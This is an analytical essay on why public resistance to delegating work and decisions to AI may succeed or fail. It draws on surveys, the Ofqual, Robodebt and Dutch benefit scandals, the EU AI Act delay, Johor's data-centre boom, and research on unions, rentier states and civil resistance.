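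People who lose a job lose more than their pay. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India with the company's support. Pay and benefits were the main motive for only 26% of workers, while the rest mainly valued a sense of purpose, their colleagues or their status. A fifth said they would stay in their job even if offered 120% of their salary to leave.

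### Why small groups fight harder

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. In a small group, one member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify the effort anyway.

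In a hypothetical example, one program costs each of a million residents $5 a year, or $5 million in all. Another costs 50 clerks $40,000 each, or $2 million in all. A campaign against either program would cost $100,000. No resident will spend much to save $5, but five clerks could pay $20,000 each and still come out ahead if they won. The clerks are therefore more likely to fight, even though the residents lose more in total.

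The clerks may also already have a union. Olson thought large groups organize mainly when the organization offers members something outsiders can't have, such as insurance or help with a grievance. People scored by the same software usually have no such organization and may not know who the others are.

Many people want political action on AI, but few do anything to bring it about. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who had read no political message about AI and automation, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they meant to sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% signed when given a link.

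Battiston and colleagues also showed some respondents a statement by an invented politician. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points. Optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign anything. A politician who starts a debate about AI therefore can't be sure of gaining supporters, because opponents will answer with their own messages.

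### Who gets the blame when machines take jobs

Even people whose jobs are at risk from machines often direct their anger elsewhere. In *Misattributed blame?*, Wu (2021) matched the jobs that Americans described in a 2016 election survey to estimates of how easily computers could do each one. She controlled for education, income, party, nationalism and several other influences. People in the jobs at highest risk had about 58% higher odds of giving a more restrictive answer on immigration than people in jobs at no risk, and about 38% higher odds on trade. Only three of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology.

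Wu suggests that part of the reason is that the public can see a factory close and move abroad, while automation happens out of view. But her data can't show that these workers blamed the wrong thing. The estimates were about future automation, so many of the workers had lost nothing yet, and they may dislike immigration for reasons the survey didn't measure.

Experiments avoid some of these problems by giving randomly chosen people different information. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three of them for *No rage against machines* (2019). According to Axios, in all three, telling people about the threat that automation posed to jobs didn't make them less hostile to immigration or trade, or more supportive of retraining.

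In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Zhang and Anil Menon later tested whether urgency would make a difference. They divided 2,440 American adults into a group that read no forecast and three groups that read that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The nearer dates generally didn't worry people more than the distant ones. Taken together, the forecasts increased concern about unemployment but didn't change support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation.

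People may think that replacing workers with machines is fair. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) asked 2,977 Americans to read about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its workforce. Some versions said machines would replace the workers, and one gave no reason. Mentioning machines didn't, on average, change the policies people wanted, and it made them more likely to think the company was justified. It also made them worry more about American jobs in general, but not about their own.

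The respondents weren't necessarily indifferent to the layoffs. Close to three-quarters supported retraining and financial help for displaced workers when the article gave no cause, so support had limited room to rise. Ladreit also studied people who said they had lost a job to robots or foreign competition. They supported tariffs and immigration limits more than others did when they didn't know why the company was cutting jobs, but not when they knew it was automating. Accurate information may therefore stop some people from blaming foreigners, though Zhang found no such effect.

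The closest comparison of AI with offshoring comes from Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*. In November 2023 they surveyed 6,000 Americans and Canadians. Each person judged four randomly chosen scenarios, out of 81, that combined changes in prices and jobs. Some people saw only scenarios about AI, and others saw only scenarios about offshoring. In one scenario, AI halved the price of smartphones and eliminated a quarter of factory jobs, but created 25% more jobs in data science.

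Respondents preferred AI to offshoring, and prices mattered to them at least as much as jobs did. This is a problem for anyone counting on public sympathy for displaced workers, because the public are also customers. *The Coming AI Backlash*, a *Foreign Affairs* article by Magistro and her co-authors, reports how respondents rated possible government responses on a scale from one to five. Retraining came first, averaging about 4, followed by regulation of AI or offshoring, immigration restrictions at 3.4 and trade restrictions at 3.2. Among Republicans, immigration restrictions averaged 4.0 and were more popular than retraining.

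Anger about lost jobs could thus give politicians a reason to raise tariffs or deport migrants while employers go on automating. Employers might even automate faster if deportations left them short of workers. But the public sometimes wants a response to automation itself. A later experiment by Wu, which Ladreit summarizes, found that people who read about automation became more willing to restrict companies' use of new technology. In a survey of 3,500 Americans by researchers at McGill University, people expected a political response when automation or offshoring caused 1,000 layoffs, but not when bankruptcy did.

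### Three revolts over decisions

People have also revolted against automated decisions that put nobody out of work. The three best-known cases involved a grading formula in England, a debt-collection scheme in Australia and a fraud-detection model in the Netherlands. Only the Dutch system used machine learning, but in all three an official body let a calculation largely settle a question about someone's life.

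England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated the grades of pupils taking A-levels, the exams that decide university places, and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then used a formula based largely on each school's past results to decide how many of each grade to award, and assigned the grades in rank order. A brilliant pupil at a school that had rarely produced top grades could miss one even if the teacher had estimated it. Pupils in very small classes kept their teachers' estimates, which helped private schools.

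Ofqual's results came out on 13 August. Almost 40% of grades, about 280,000, were lower than the teachers had recommended. Pupils protested outside the education ministry in London, and on 17 August the government let them have their teachers' grades.

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, took more than three years to stop. It was meant to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The software divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, and then claimed benefits while earning nothing, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and to owe money. The person then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

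The full scheme began in mid-2016, and the government claimed unlawful debts from more than 430,000 people. They received their letters separately, and some assumed the mistake was their own. From early 2017 a volunteer campaign called #NotMyDebt collected their stories online, which showed that the same error was happening across the country. A court ruling took longer, partly because the government could end a case by cancelling the debt, as it did with one test case in 2019. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November, about a week before a federal court declared another person's debt unlawful.

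The Dutch case lasted longest. In 2013 the tax authority began using a model to choose which childcare benefit applications officials should check. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk and gave officials no explanation for a high score. The authority also interpreted the law so strictly that a parent could have to repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a small mistake.

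The Dutch government has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims, though the model can't explain all of their cases, because some began before 2013. The scandal became public largely because a lawyer noticed that many clients of one childminding agency had lost their benefits. Journalists and a few members of parliament then spent years extracting documents from the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021, more than seven years after the model came into use.

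Robodebt affected more people than the exam formula, so the number of people harmed doesn't explain why England took days and the other two countries took years. The pupils all learned their grades on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected. Universities were filling places that week, so nobody could wait for an inquiry. Ministers could also easily switch to the teachers' grades, which already existed. The people on benefits had none of these advantages, and officials treated many of them as cheats, which made others slower to believe them.

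These cases are evidence against the idea that people fight only for jobs. Each victim had a specific loss and a document to prove it, much like a dismissed worker with a termination letter. A debt of several thousand dollars is also a concentrated harm in Olson's sense, even if hundreds of thousands of people have one. But for years the Australian and Dutch victims lacked a way to find each other.

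But the protesters were mostly angry about bad results, and might have accepted the same methods if the results had been good. After the English government adopted the teachers' grades, the share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before. These grades were hardly a more accurate measure of what pupils knew, but few pupils complained. The government could probably have kept an equally generous formula, even though it would have taken just as much of the decision away from teachers.

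### Laws on who decides

Laws on automated decisions, such as California's ban on dismissal by software alone, mostly address the same kind of visible loss. Governor Newsom signed the ban in September 2026. He had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, partly because it would have required employers to notify workers about even harmless tools. Such notice would have done more than the ban to reveal gradual delegation.

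The word "alone" also leaves employers a lot of room to rely on automated recommendations. A manager who spends 20 seconds on each of 90 recommendations can approve them all in half an hour and say that a human made every decision. A similar rule in the European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. EU courts have had to decide how much human involvement is enough.

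In 2023, two courts took a fairly strict view of automated decisions. An appeal court in Amsterdam found that the human role in Uber's dismissal of several drivers was little more than symbolic. The EU's highest court held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it when refusing a loan. These rulings could apply to a manager who approves everything the software recommends, but only if someone loses a job or is refused a loan, suspects that software was responsible, and sues. No comparable rule limits how far a minister may rely on a chatbot when deciding what the law should be.

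### When people only consult AI

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. Critics replied that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT. His spokesman said Kristersson didn't share sensitive information with it. The story made headlines abroad, but campaigners had no dismissed worker or wrongly accused parent to organize around. Nobody outside the prime minister's office could tell whether the software had changed a decision.

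People do seem to think less of someone who admits to using AI. In 13 experiments, which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), people trusted others less after learning that they had used AI for their work. The settings included teachers who graded with it and managers who wrote with it. This disapproval may reduce openness more than it reduces use, since a manager can avoid it by keeping quiet. (Schilke and Reimann found that people lost even more trust when somebody else exposed the use, so keeping quiet carries a risk.)

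The disapproval may also fade as more people use AI themselves. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 British adults use generative AI. Those who used it became more positive about the technology and didn't feel their own jobs were at greater risk. One session is much less than months of use at work, but the result suggests that people who delegate tasks to AI won't necessarily become alarmed about it.

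### Which handovers people are likely to resist

Sudden, large-scale handovers will probably continue to meet the strongest resistance, especially if people can see what a human would have decided. A government can avoid much of this resistance by introducing the same system one region at a time and not asking officials to record their own judgement first. It may do so without intending to hide anything, since cautious administrators often introduce systems in stages. The Dutch and Australian cases suggest that when the people harmed are poor or under suspicion, resistance may take years to develop, even if the losses are severe.

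Professionals are the main exception to the rule that people don't fight over authority. Chueri and Törnberg point out that a worker can lose power when a model displaces her professional judgement, well before she loses her job. Film directors bargained for control over AI-generated footage because such decisions are their work and give them their standing. A doctor whose hospital orders her to follow the software has a similar reason to object, and her colleagues may join her.

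A worker who consults software by choice, finds that it is usually right, and gradually stops checking it has much less reason to object than one who loses her job to it. Managers and elected politicians could restrict the practice, but they also have less reason to object because it saves them time. If the software's advice is good enough that voters get acceptable results, there may never be a group of victims to start a backlash.

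## Competition between places as a limit on resistance

When people fight a handover to AI and win, their victory covers only one city, state or country. According to the competition argument, a place that restrains AI loses business or power to places that don't, so its government drops the restraints or never imposes them.

In American politics the feared rival is usually China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) recounts that President Trump long insisted that regulating AI would hold back American companies and help China lead. Kulveit and colleagues expect more generally that a country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation will lose ground to countries that give more of this work to AI. They write that those who resist will "eventually be displaced by those who do not". Moving first would bring the largest gains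 in military uses, economic planning and diplomacy, so no government would want to wait.

A place that restricts AI can lose out because companies leave, or because they stay and become slower than their foreign rivals. Film studios and data-centre developers can move elsewhere. European governments have worried more about their companies falling behind.

### What can move

A company gains little by leaving a place if it loses its customers there. Waymo can't serve riders in New York from Texas, and a hospital has to be near its patients. Shippers can divert some cargo to another coast, but only if the ports there have room. But a film shot in Hungary can sell as many tickets in Los Angeles as one shot locally, and a company can serve a chatbot from almost anywhere.

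Local law can still apply to software that runs elsewhere. A Californian employer who lets a program dismiss a worker breaks California's law wherever the program runs. But if the rule becomes expensive to follow, the employer may be able to move the job itself to another state, which is much easier with office work than with nursing.

Film production shows how much work a place can lose even when that work is only partly mobile. On-location filming in greater Los Angeles fell from 23,480 shoot days in 2024 to 19,694 in 2025, according to FilmLA's *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum* (2026). The second quarter of 2026 had 4,711 shoot days, down from 5,394 a year earlier. Scripted production was already shrinking. TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024* counts 157 scripted productions shot in Los Angeles County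 and released in 2024, down from 228 in 2022.

AI rules don't seem to have caused this. Masunaga (2026) attributes it to competition from other states and countries, the after-effects of the pandemic and the 2023 strikes, and spending cuts at the studios. California responded with a bigger tax credit, which brought 170 films and shows to the state in a year. According to TheWrap's *Los Angeles On-Location Production Sinks 12% Despite New Tax Credits* (2026), TV dramas, which employ a lot of people, were holding on, while reality shows kept leaving. Most reality shows can't claim the credit, so it may well have kept some of the dramas from leaving too.

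The unions' AI clauses therefore have to hold up in an industry that can already film more cheaply elsewhere. Some of the protection applies abroad, because SAG-AFTRA requires its members to work under a union contract anywhere in the world. But Hungarian extras aren't members, so a studio that finds the rules on background actors too expensive can hire extras in Budapest.

### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

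Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 without passing a law. Developers learned of the pause when they couldn't get permits, and the government acknowledged it only in late 2020, according to BeBeez. The decision came from officials worried about electricity, water and climate targets, not from a public campaign. It still shows what can happen when a government refuses data centres, because developers could look to the Malaysian state of Johor, across a one-kilometre causeway.

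Singapore had about 1,000 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2021, according to its Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). Johor had only about 10 megawatts running at the start of the decade, based on a figure in Mallesons' *Can the data centre goldrush go green*. The property consultancy Knight Frank estimated that by mid-2026 Johor had 1,110 megawatts and Singapore 1,118, as reported in BusinessToday's *Johor Propels Malaysia In Asia Pacific* (2026). Developers planned another 8,542 megawatts in Johor.

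These numbers are rough. The research firm BMI counts only 925.6 megawatts of data centre capacity running in all of Malaysia, and many planned centres may never be built. But on any count, Johor went from almost nothing to one of the largest markets in Asia.

It is less clear how much of this Singapore would otherwise have had. iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* reports that Singapore added roughly 150 megawatts a year between 2015 and 2020. At that rate it would have added about 750 megawatts in the five years after 2021, but it added about 120. The difference of 630 megawatts is a little over half of Johor's present capacity. Much of the rest probably reflects demand for AI that nobody expected in 2019, and Johor would have won some of it anyway because it has more land.

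Singapore has kept limiting data centres despite competition. It ended its pause on new ones in 2022 but remained selective, and its provisional award of 200 megawatts in 2026 was far below what companies had asked for, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore’s limited data centre capacity could drive more demand to Johor*. Singapore can be selective because its companies can rent computing from neighbouring Johor. The limits saved power and water in Singapore, but there is no sign that they led anyone there to delegate less to AI.

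Johor now faces the problems that Singapore avoided. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects data centres to account for about 40% of the state's electricity demand by 2035 (Hsiao, 2026, *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*). Residents of Gelang Patah, a district of Johor, held Malaysia's first public protest against a data centre, over dust, water and other issues. Another project, near Kuala Lumpur, went on hold after neighbours objected. The benefits for local workers are modest. *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026) gives an official forecast of 4,053 jobs from the 27 projects, or nearly $14 million of investment per job.

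Malaysia has also begun to charge the biggest users more for power and to review projects more strictly. This has led some operators to consider Thailand and Vietnam, according to BMI, cited in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI需求强劲 柔佛成马国数据中心龙头*. Developers would eventually run out of places to build if opposition followed them to every new host, but each round has taken years to form, and the data centres built in the meantime keep running.

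The American towns and states that passed moratoriums face the same difficulty, though President Trump may have unintentionally helped them. In November 2026, while urging communities to accept data centres in return for payment, he said he wouldn't allow American companies to build them abroad. He gave no details, but if he did block foreign sites, developers would have fewer alternatives, and a state that refused them would have more leverage.

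### Europe's delay

A company can't escape the European Union's AI Act by moving, because the act covers anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, wherever they are based. European politicians feared instead that their own companies would fall behind. In a 2024 report, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, blamed burdensome regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology. The next year the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the act. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and it became law in July 2026, days before the main duties on "high-risk" systems were due to begin.

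These duties cover software that helps to choose job applicants, mark students, approve loans or assess benefit claims, and they require its makers to design it so that a person can oversee and override it. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Competitiveness was one reason for the delay. Another was that the organizations writing the technical standards were running late, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what the duties required. That is a decent argument for waiting, but it could justify another delay in 2027 if the standards are late again.

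Much of the EU's AI Act stayed in force. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring and, with exceptions for medicine and safety, software that infers employees' emotions at work. Developers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties since August 2025. The 2026 law added bans, from December, on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. European legislators postponed the rules that would have cost thousands of ordinary businesses money, but kept those that applied to practices few businesses relied on or to a small number of large developers, most of them American. Competition weakened the part of the act that would have done most to keep people in charge of decisions.

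### Why genetically modified crops are different

Europe has resisted genetically modified (GM) crops for almost 30 years and has lost some business as a result. The EU stopped approving new ones in 1998. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay broke trade rules. By then the EU had resumed approvals, mostly for imports, but its farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize found mainly in Spain. In 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation without proving that a crop was dangerous, and 17 of the 28 promptly did so across their whole territory. Governments kept the bans even though the German chemical company BASF had already moved the headquarters of its plant-science business to North Carolina, blaming a lack of acceptance in Europe.

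Resistance to GM crops took hold just after mad-cow disease had badly damaged public trust in official assurances about food. Greenpeace and other campaigners pressured supermarkets, and by 1999 the big British chains were removing GM ingredients from their own brands. Labels then let shoppers avoid what remained. Shoppers gave up very little, because the crops mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects and didn't make food noticeably cheaper or better. Subsidies also made it easier for European farmers to do without GM crops.

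Europe still imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya products a year, mostly genetically modified, to feed its animals, and shops don't have to label the meat and milk as coming from animals fed on modified crops. Like Singapore with its data centres, Europe kept the unwanted part of the business off its own land and bought the product from abroad.

Even this resistance has weakened a little. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the GM rules. The exemption covers plants with changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and food made from them needs no label. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides don't qualify, and crops with genes from unrelated species remain under the old rules. Supporters of the exemption again argued that Europe was falling behind.

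AI would be harder to refuse for as long as Europe refused GM maize. A laboratory can test a sack of maize for foreign genes, but nobody can reliably tell from a letter whether software made the decision it reports. Many Europeans already use chatbots and would miss them. Doing without GM maize cost Europe some farm income, while doing without AI could affect productivity in most of the economy. Refusing AI could also raise fears of military defeat, which refusing GM maize never did.

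### When a large market exports its rules

Large markets can sometimes impose their preferences on other places instead of losing business to them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version the Brussels effect. A company that can't afford to leave the EU will follow EU rules worldwide if that is cheaper than making a separate version for Europe. In farming, Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant GM wheat in 2004, partly because North American growers feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would reject their whole crop. Keeping modified and ordinary grain apart would have been difficult and expensive.

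Some AI rules could spread the same way. A developer trains a large model once and sells it in many countries, so if Europe requires particular tests before release, the version sold elsewhere will probably have passed them too. But a bank can easily have a person review loan refusals in France and leave them to software elsewhere, so rules that keep people involved in individual decisions are among the least likely to spread. Companies can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with one of its models in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation.

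### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Rival states could restrain AI without falling behind each other if they acted together. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. He said the two countries would keep competing.

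Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after the US tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology. Back in Washington, Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but didn't say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

The most relevant result for delegation is that, according to Bessent, the two presidents agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to be especially strong in defence, so a joint limit there would be valuable. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the agreement. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Neither government has explained which decisions the agreement covers or how the other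 could check compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

The incident channel has a better chance of working, because neither the US nor China wants a runaway system to shut down its hospitals. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. That could give both countries a reason to pass a domestic reporting law. But the experts VOA interviewed didn't expect the talks to extend to comprehensive rules on AI, so a government that limits its country's most capable models will still have to worry that the other won't do the same.

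Many of the disputed rules could work without China's agreement. If Illinois required a nurse rather than AI to decide which emergency patients were seen first, its hospitals might have higher costs, but the rule would not improve China's models or weapons. Fear of China is a much better reason to oppose limits on developing the most powerful systems than to oppose rules on how hospitals, employers and benefit offices use them.

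## Which forms of resistance work when labour is no longer needed

Popular resistance could weaken even in a country with no foreign rivals, because much of people's leverage depends on employers and governments needing their work. Strikes depend on that need most directly.

### How a strike loses force

Suppose a company produces output worth V a day and a strike halts a share h of it, so the company loses hV a day. For illustration, say V is $1 million and the strikers demand a contract that would cost the company $9 million.

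- If h is 90%, the company loses $900,000 a day, and ten days of strike cost it as much as the contract.
- If h is 50%, it loses $500,000 a day and could hold out for 18 days at the same cost.
- If h is 5%, it loses $50,000 a day and could hold out for 180 days.

A striker who normally earns $200 a day would give up $2,000 in the first case and $36,000 in the last.

The company also saves the strikers' wages. If 300 people walk out, it saves $60,000 a day, which hardly matters when it is losing $900,000. But at 5% the saving is larger than the loss, so the company makes money from the strike. An employer would usually have dismissed such workers already, unless a contract guaranteed their jobs.

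The share h differs from the share of work that people still do. A few port watchmen could have stopped most of Long Beach's cargo. If production takes ten steps in a row and machines do nine of them, the people who do the tenth can still stop everything until a machine does that step too. A union in that position might seem strong until shortly before it loses its power. In a call centre, where each person works separately, a union's leverage would shrink more gradually.

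Strikes could lose their force even without mass unemployment. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* imagines a future in which machines do the essential work and people move into jobs where customers want a human, such as personal chef, craft brewer or fitness instructor. If they all went on strike, the country would still have food, power and an army. Services already make up about 80% of the French economy, but workers in the rest of it can still paralyse the country, and the essay suggests that office workers benefit from that leverage without having much of their own. It acknowledges that this idea is hard to test, because it predicts no visible change until machines take over the last essential jobs. But some jobs where people want a human are also essential, such as nursing, and New York's hospitals could not have ignored a strike by nurses.

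### What robots have already done to unions

There is some evidence that automation weakens unions, though the measured effects are modest. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) estimated union membership by region and industry in 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018. It combined surveys with census data because most of these countries publish only a national figure. An increase of one standard deviation in a region's exposure to robots reduced the share of workers in unions by about 0.18 percentage points. This is 34.4% of a standard deviation, but the standard deviation is small because the study had already removed fixed differences between regions and each country's trend. For comparison, membership was falling by about 0.38 points a year on average.

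The decline in unionization happened mainly because employment moved to industries with fewer union members. Within the industries that installed more robots, the share of workers who belonged to a union did not clearly fall. A union can therefore keep the same share of a car plant's workers as members while the plant employs fewer people and most new jobs in the region are in shops and offices it has never organized.

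Balcázar (2022), in *Unions and robots*, compared American congressional districts between 2004 and 2014 to measure how robot adoption affected politics. He used robot adoption in five European countries to isolate the part of American adoption that came from advances in technology. One additional robot per thousand workers each year reduced the number of union members by 2.6%, or about 700 people. It also made members of Congress less likely to vote as the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, wanted. He puts that drop at two percentage points in the abstract but at about 1.2 in the main results.

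Adding one robot per thousand workers every year is a very fast increase, since Presidente's average country had less than half a robot per thousand workers in total in 2013. Balcázar also found no clear effect on the number of workers who went on strike, although he theorizes that strikes cost employers less once machines do the work.

Averages may hide large differences between places. Becher and Stegmueller, in *Machines Against Workers?*, found that the effect of robots on union membership varied significantly across 722 American labour markets. All three studies concern industrial robots, which replace only some workers, so they can't show what would happen to unions if machines could replace nearly everyone.

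### Why votes might lose their force too

The argument that automation threatens elections, even though people can vote without a job, starts from the state's dependence on taxpayers and soldiers. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Charles Tilly traced representative institutions partly to the bargains that European rulers struck with their subjects in order to fight wars.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews the research on why democracy spread and asks which of the causes automation would remove. He finds three main reasons for elites to share power:

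- They needed soldiers and war taxes. Most European laws on universal suffrage came around the time of major wars.
- They needed educated workers, which made public schooling worth paying for.
- They had less to fear from poor voters as incomes became more equal and the rich could move their money abroad to escape high taxes.

Drones could reduce the need for soldiers, and AI could reduce the need for educated workers. If most income went to the owners of machines, inequality would rise and the rich would have more to lose from an election. Von Knebel adds that AI might help dictators process enough information to run an economy well, which the Soviet Union's planners could never do.

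He doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason for democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens aren't noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of how much a government fears its people. The English labourers who helped frighten voters into supporting reform in 1831 did so mostly by burning barns and breaking machines. If fear did matter, automation could reduce it too. Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, thinks AI seems to strengthen the state's ability to monitor and repress people.

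Elections might survive long after a government stopped needing workers and the original reasons for holding them had gone. Judges, parties, officials and wealthy people who fear one another all have reasons to keep rules that they understand. For example, a billionaire who helps a president ignore the courts can no longer count on the courts to protect his property from the president. But fewer powerful people would have a reason to defend elections.

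### What oil states can tell us

Oil-rich rentier states are the nearest thing to a test of this argument. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the comparison to AI in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that governments invest in schools, roads and honest courts partly because the people who benefit will later pay taxes. A government that gets its revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to make those investments.

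Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe a large body of research, much of it following a 2001 study by Michael Ross, which holds that oil makes a country more likely to be autocratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They compared each country with its own past over a long period, in some cases from 1800, and found that relying more on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. In their view, many oil states would have been autocratic even without oil.

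Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to do harm only in the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. Before then, much of the money never reached the rulers. If that is right, who collects the income matters as much as where it comes from. Income from AI would go to companies first, so it might free them from depending on workers well before it freed any government.

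Norway is the usual example of a country that found oil and stayed democratic. It already had stable elections, a capable civil service and a free press when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, so Norway still depends heavily on workers. Its example shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, which is much easier than surviving the end of the need for labour.

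Drago and Laine also describe a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had one ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, early deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to credible threats of revolt, which led Gulf rulers, especially Oman's, to buy off their people with public services.

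A ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still look after them if he is afraid of them. Omanis, for example, gained hospitals and schools, but not the power to choose their ruler. Drago and Laine don't expect even such concessions to last under AI, because better surveillance and armed drones would make revolts less frightening, and a ruler can withdraw services once the danger has passed.

Every oil state has also needed people to run its ministries, guard its palaces and extract the oil, but a state with sufficiently capable AI might not. Even if Haber and Menaldo are right about oil, their evidence comes from governments that needed less tax from their people but still needed much of their work.

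### Are retired people a counterexample?

Retired people do little paid work and can't strike, but politicians are very careful not to upset them. In the United States, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with roughly half of those under 25. Since 2011 the British government has usually raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5%, a policy known as the "triple lock". *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* includes the power of retired people in what it considers the most likely reason its argument could be wrong.

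Retired people are good evidence that a group can keep its political power without working. But they live in states that still depend on workers, who have several reasons to support them. Workers expect to retire themselves, and many have parents who would need their help if pensions fell. Retired people can also say that they paid for their pensions while they worked, which someone who had never found a job could not say. And if a government cancelled elections to avoid paying pensions, it would face soldiers, officials and workers who had lost their votes too.

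Retired people are therefore evidence that not everyone has to be useful to the state, but not of what happens when hardly anyone is. Kuwait is a little closer to that situation, because oil pays for most of the government and foreigners do most of the private-sector work. Its elected parliament had real power to obstruct ministers until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. He met little open resistance, and citizens kept their government jobs and benefits.

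### Courts, purchases and permits

A court can deny legal force to what a company or government wants to do, and a single claimant can win even if nobody needs that person's work. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped the SyRI welfare-fraud system because it violated the right to private life. But a court needs a law to apply and officials who will obey its orders. A legislature can change the law, as Texas's did when it overrode Austin's rules for ride-hailing drivers.

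Boycotts work by withholding customers' money, so they would weaken as people lost their wages. Companies might also find other buyers. Drago and Laine expect firms to trade more with one another in land, energy, computing power and robots, until parts of the economy hardly involve human customers.

Some business owners may want to protect consumers' incomes. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) examines how automation could cause an economic decline that harms the owners of capital as well as workers. A company that sells cheap clothes to millions of people has much more reason to support policies that maintain those people's incomes than a company that sells chips to data centres.

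Residents can withhold land by refusing building permits, and AI companies will need land even if they no longer need workers. This makes permits one of the more durable forms of leverage, and that leverage could grow if AI companies wanted to build faster. But once companies had enough computers running to do most of the work, residents could slow further growth without being able to reverse the handover of work to AI.

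### Protesters, soldiers and engineers

Mass protest has often worked against governments that didn't want to listen. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had fallen below 34%, and that violent campaigns had done even worse.

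Chenoweth's explanation is partly that recent campaigns were smaller and relied more on demonstrations than on strikes and other kinds of non-cooperation. Governments had also become better at watching and dividing their opponents. Part of the strength of protest, then, has come from people withholding their work. The figures don't apply directly to AI, since a campaign for a rule on automated dismissals asks much less of a government than a campaign to remove it from power.

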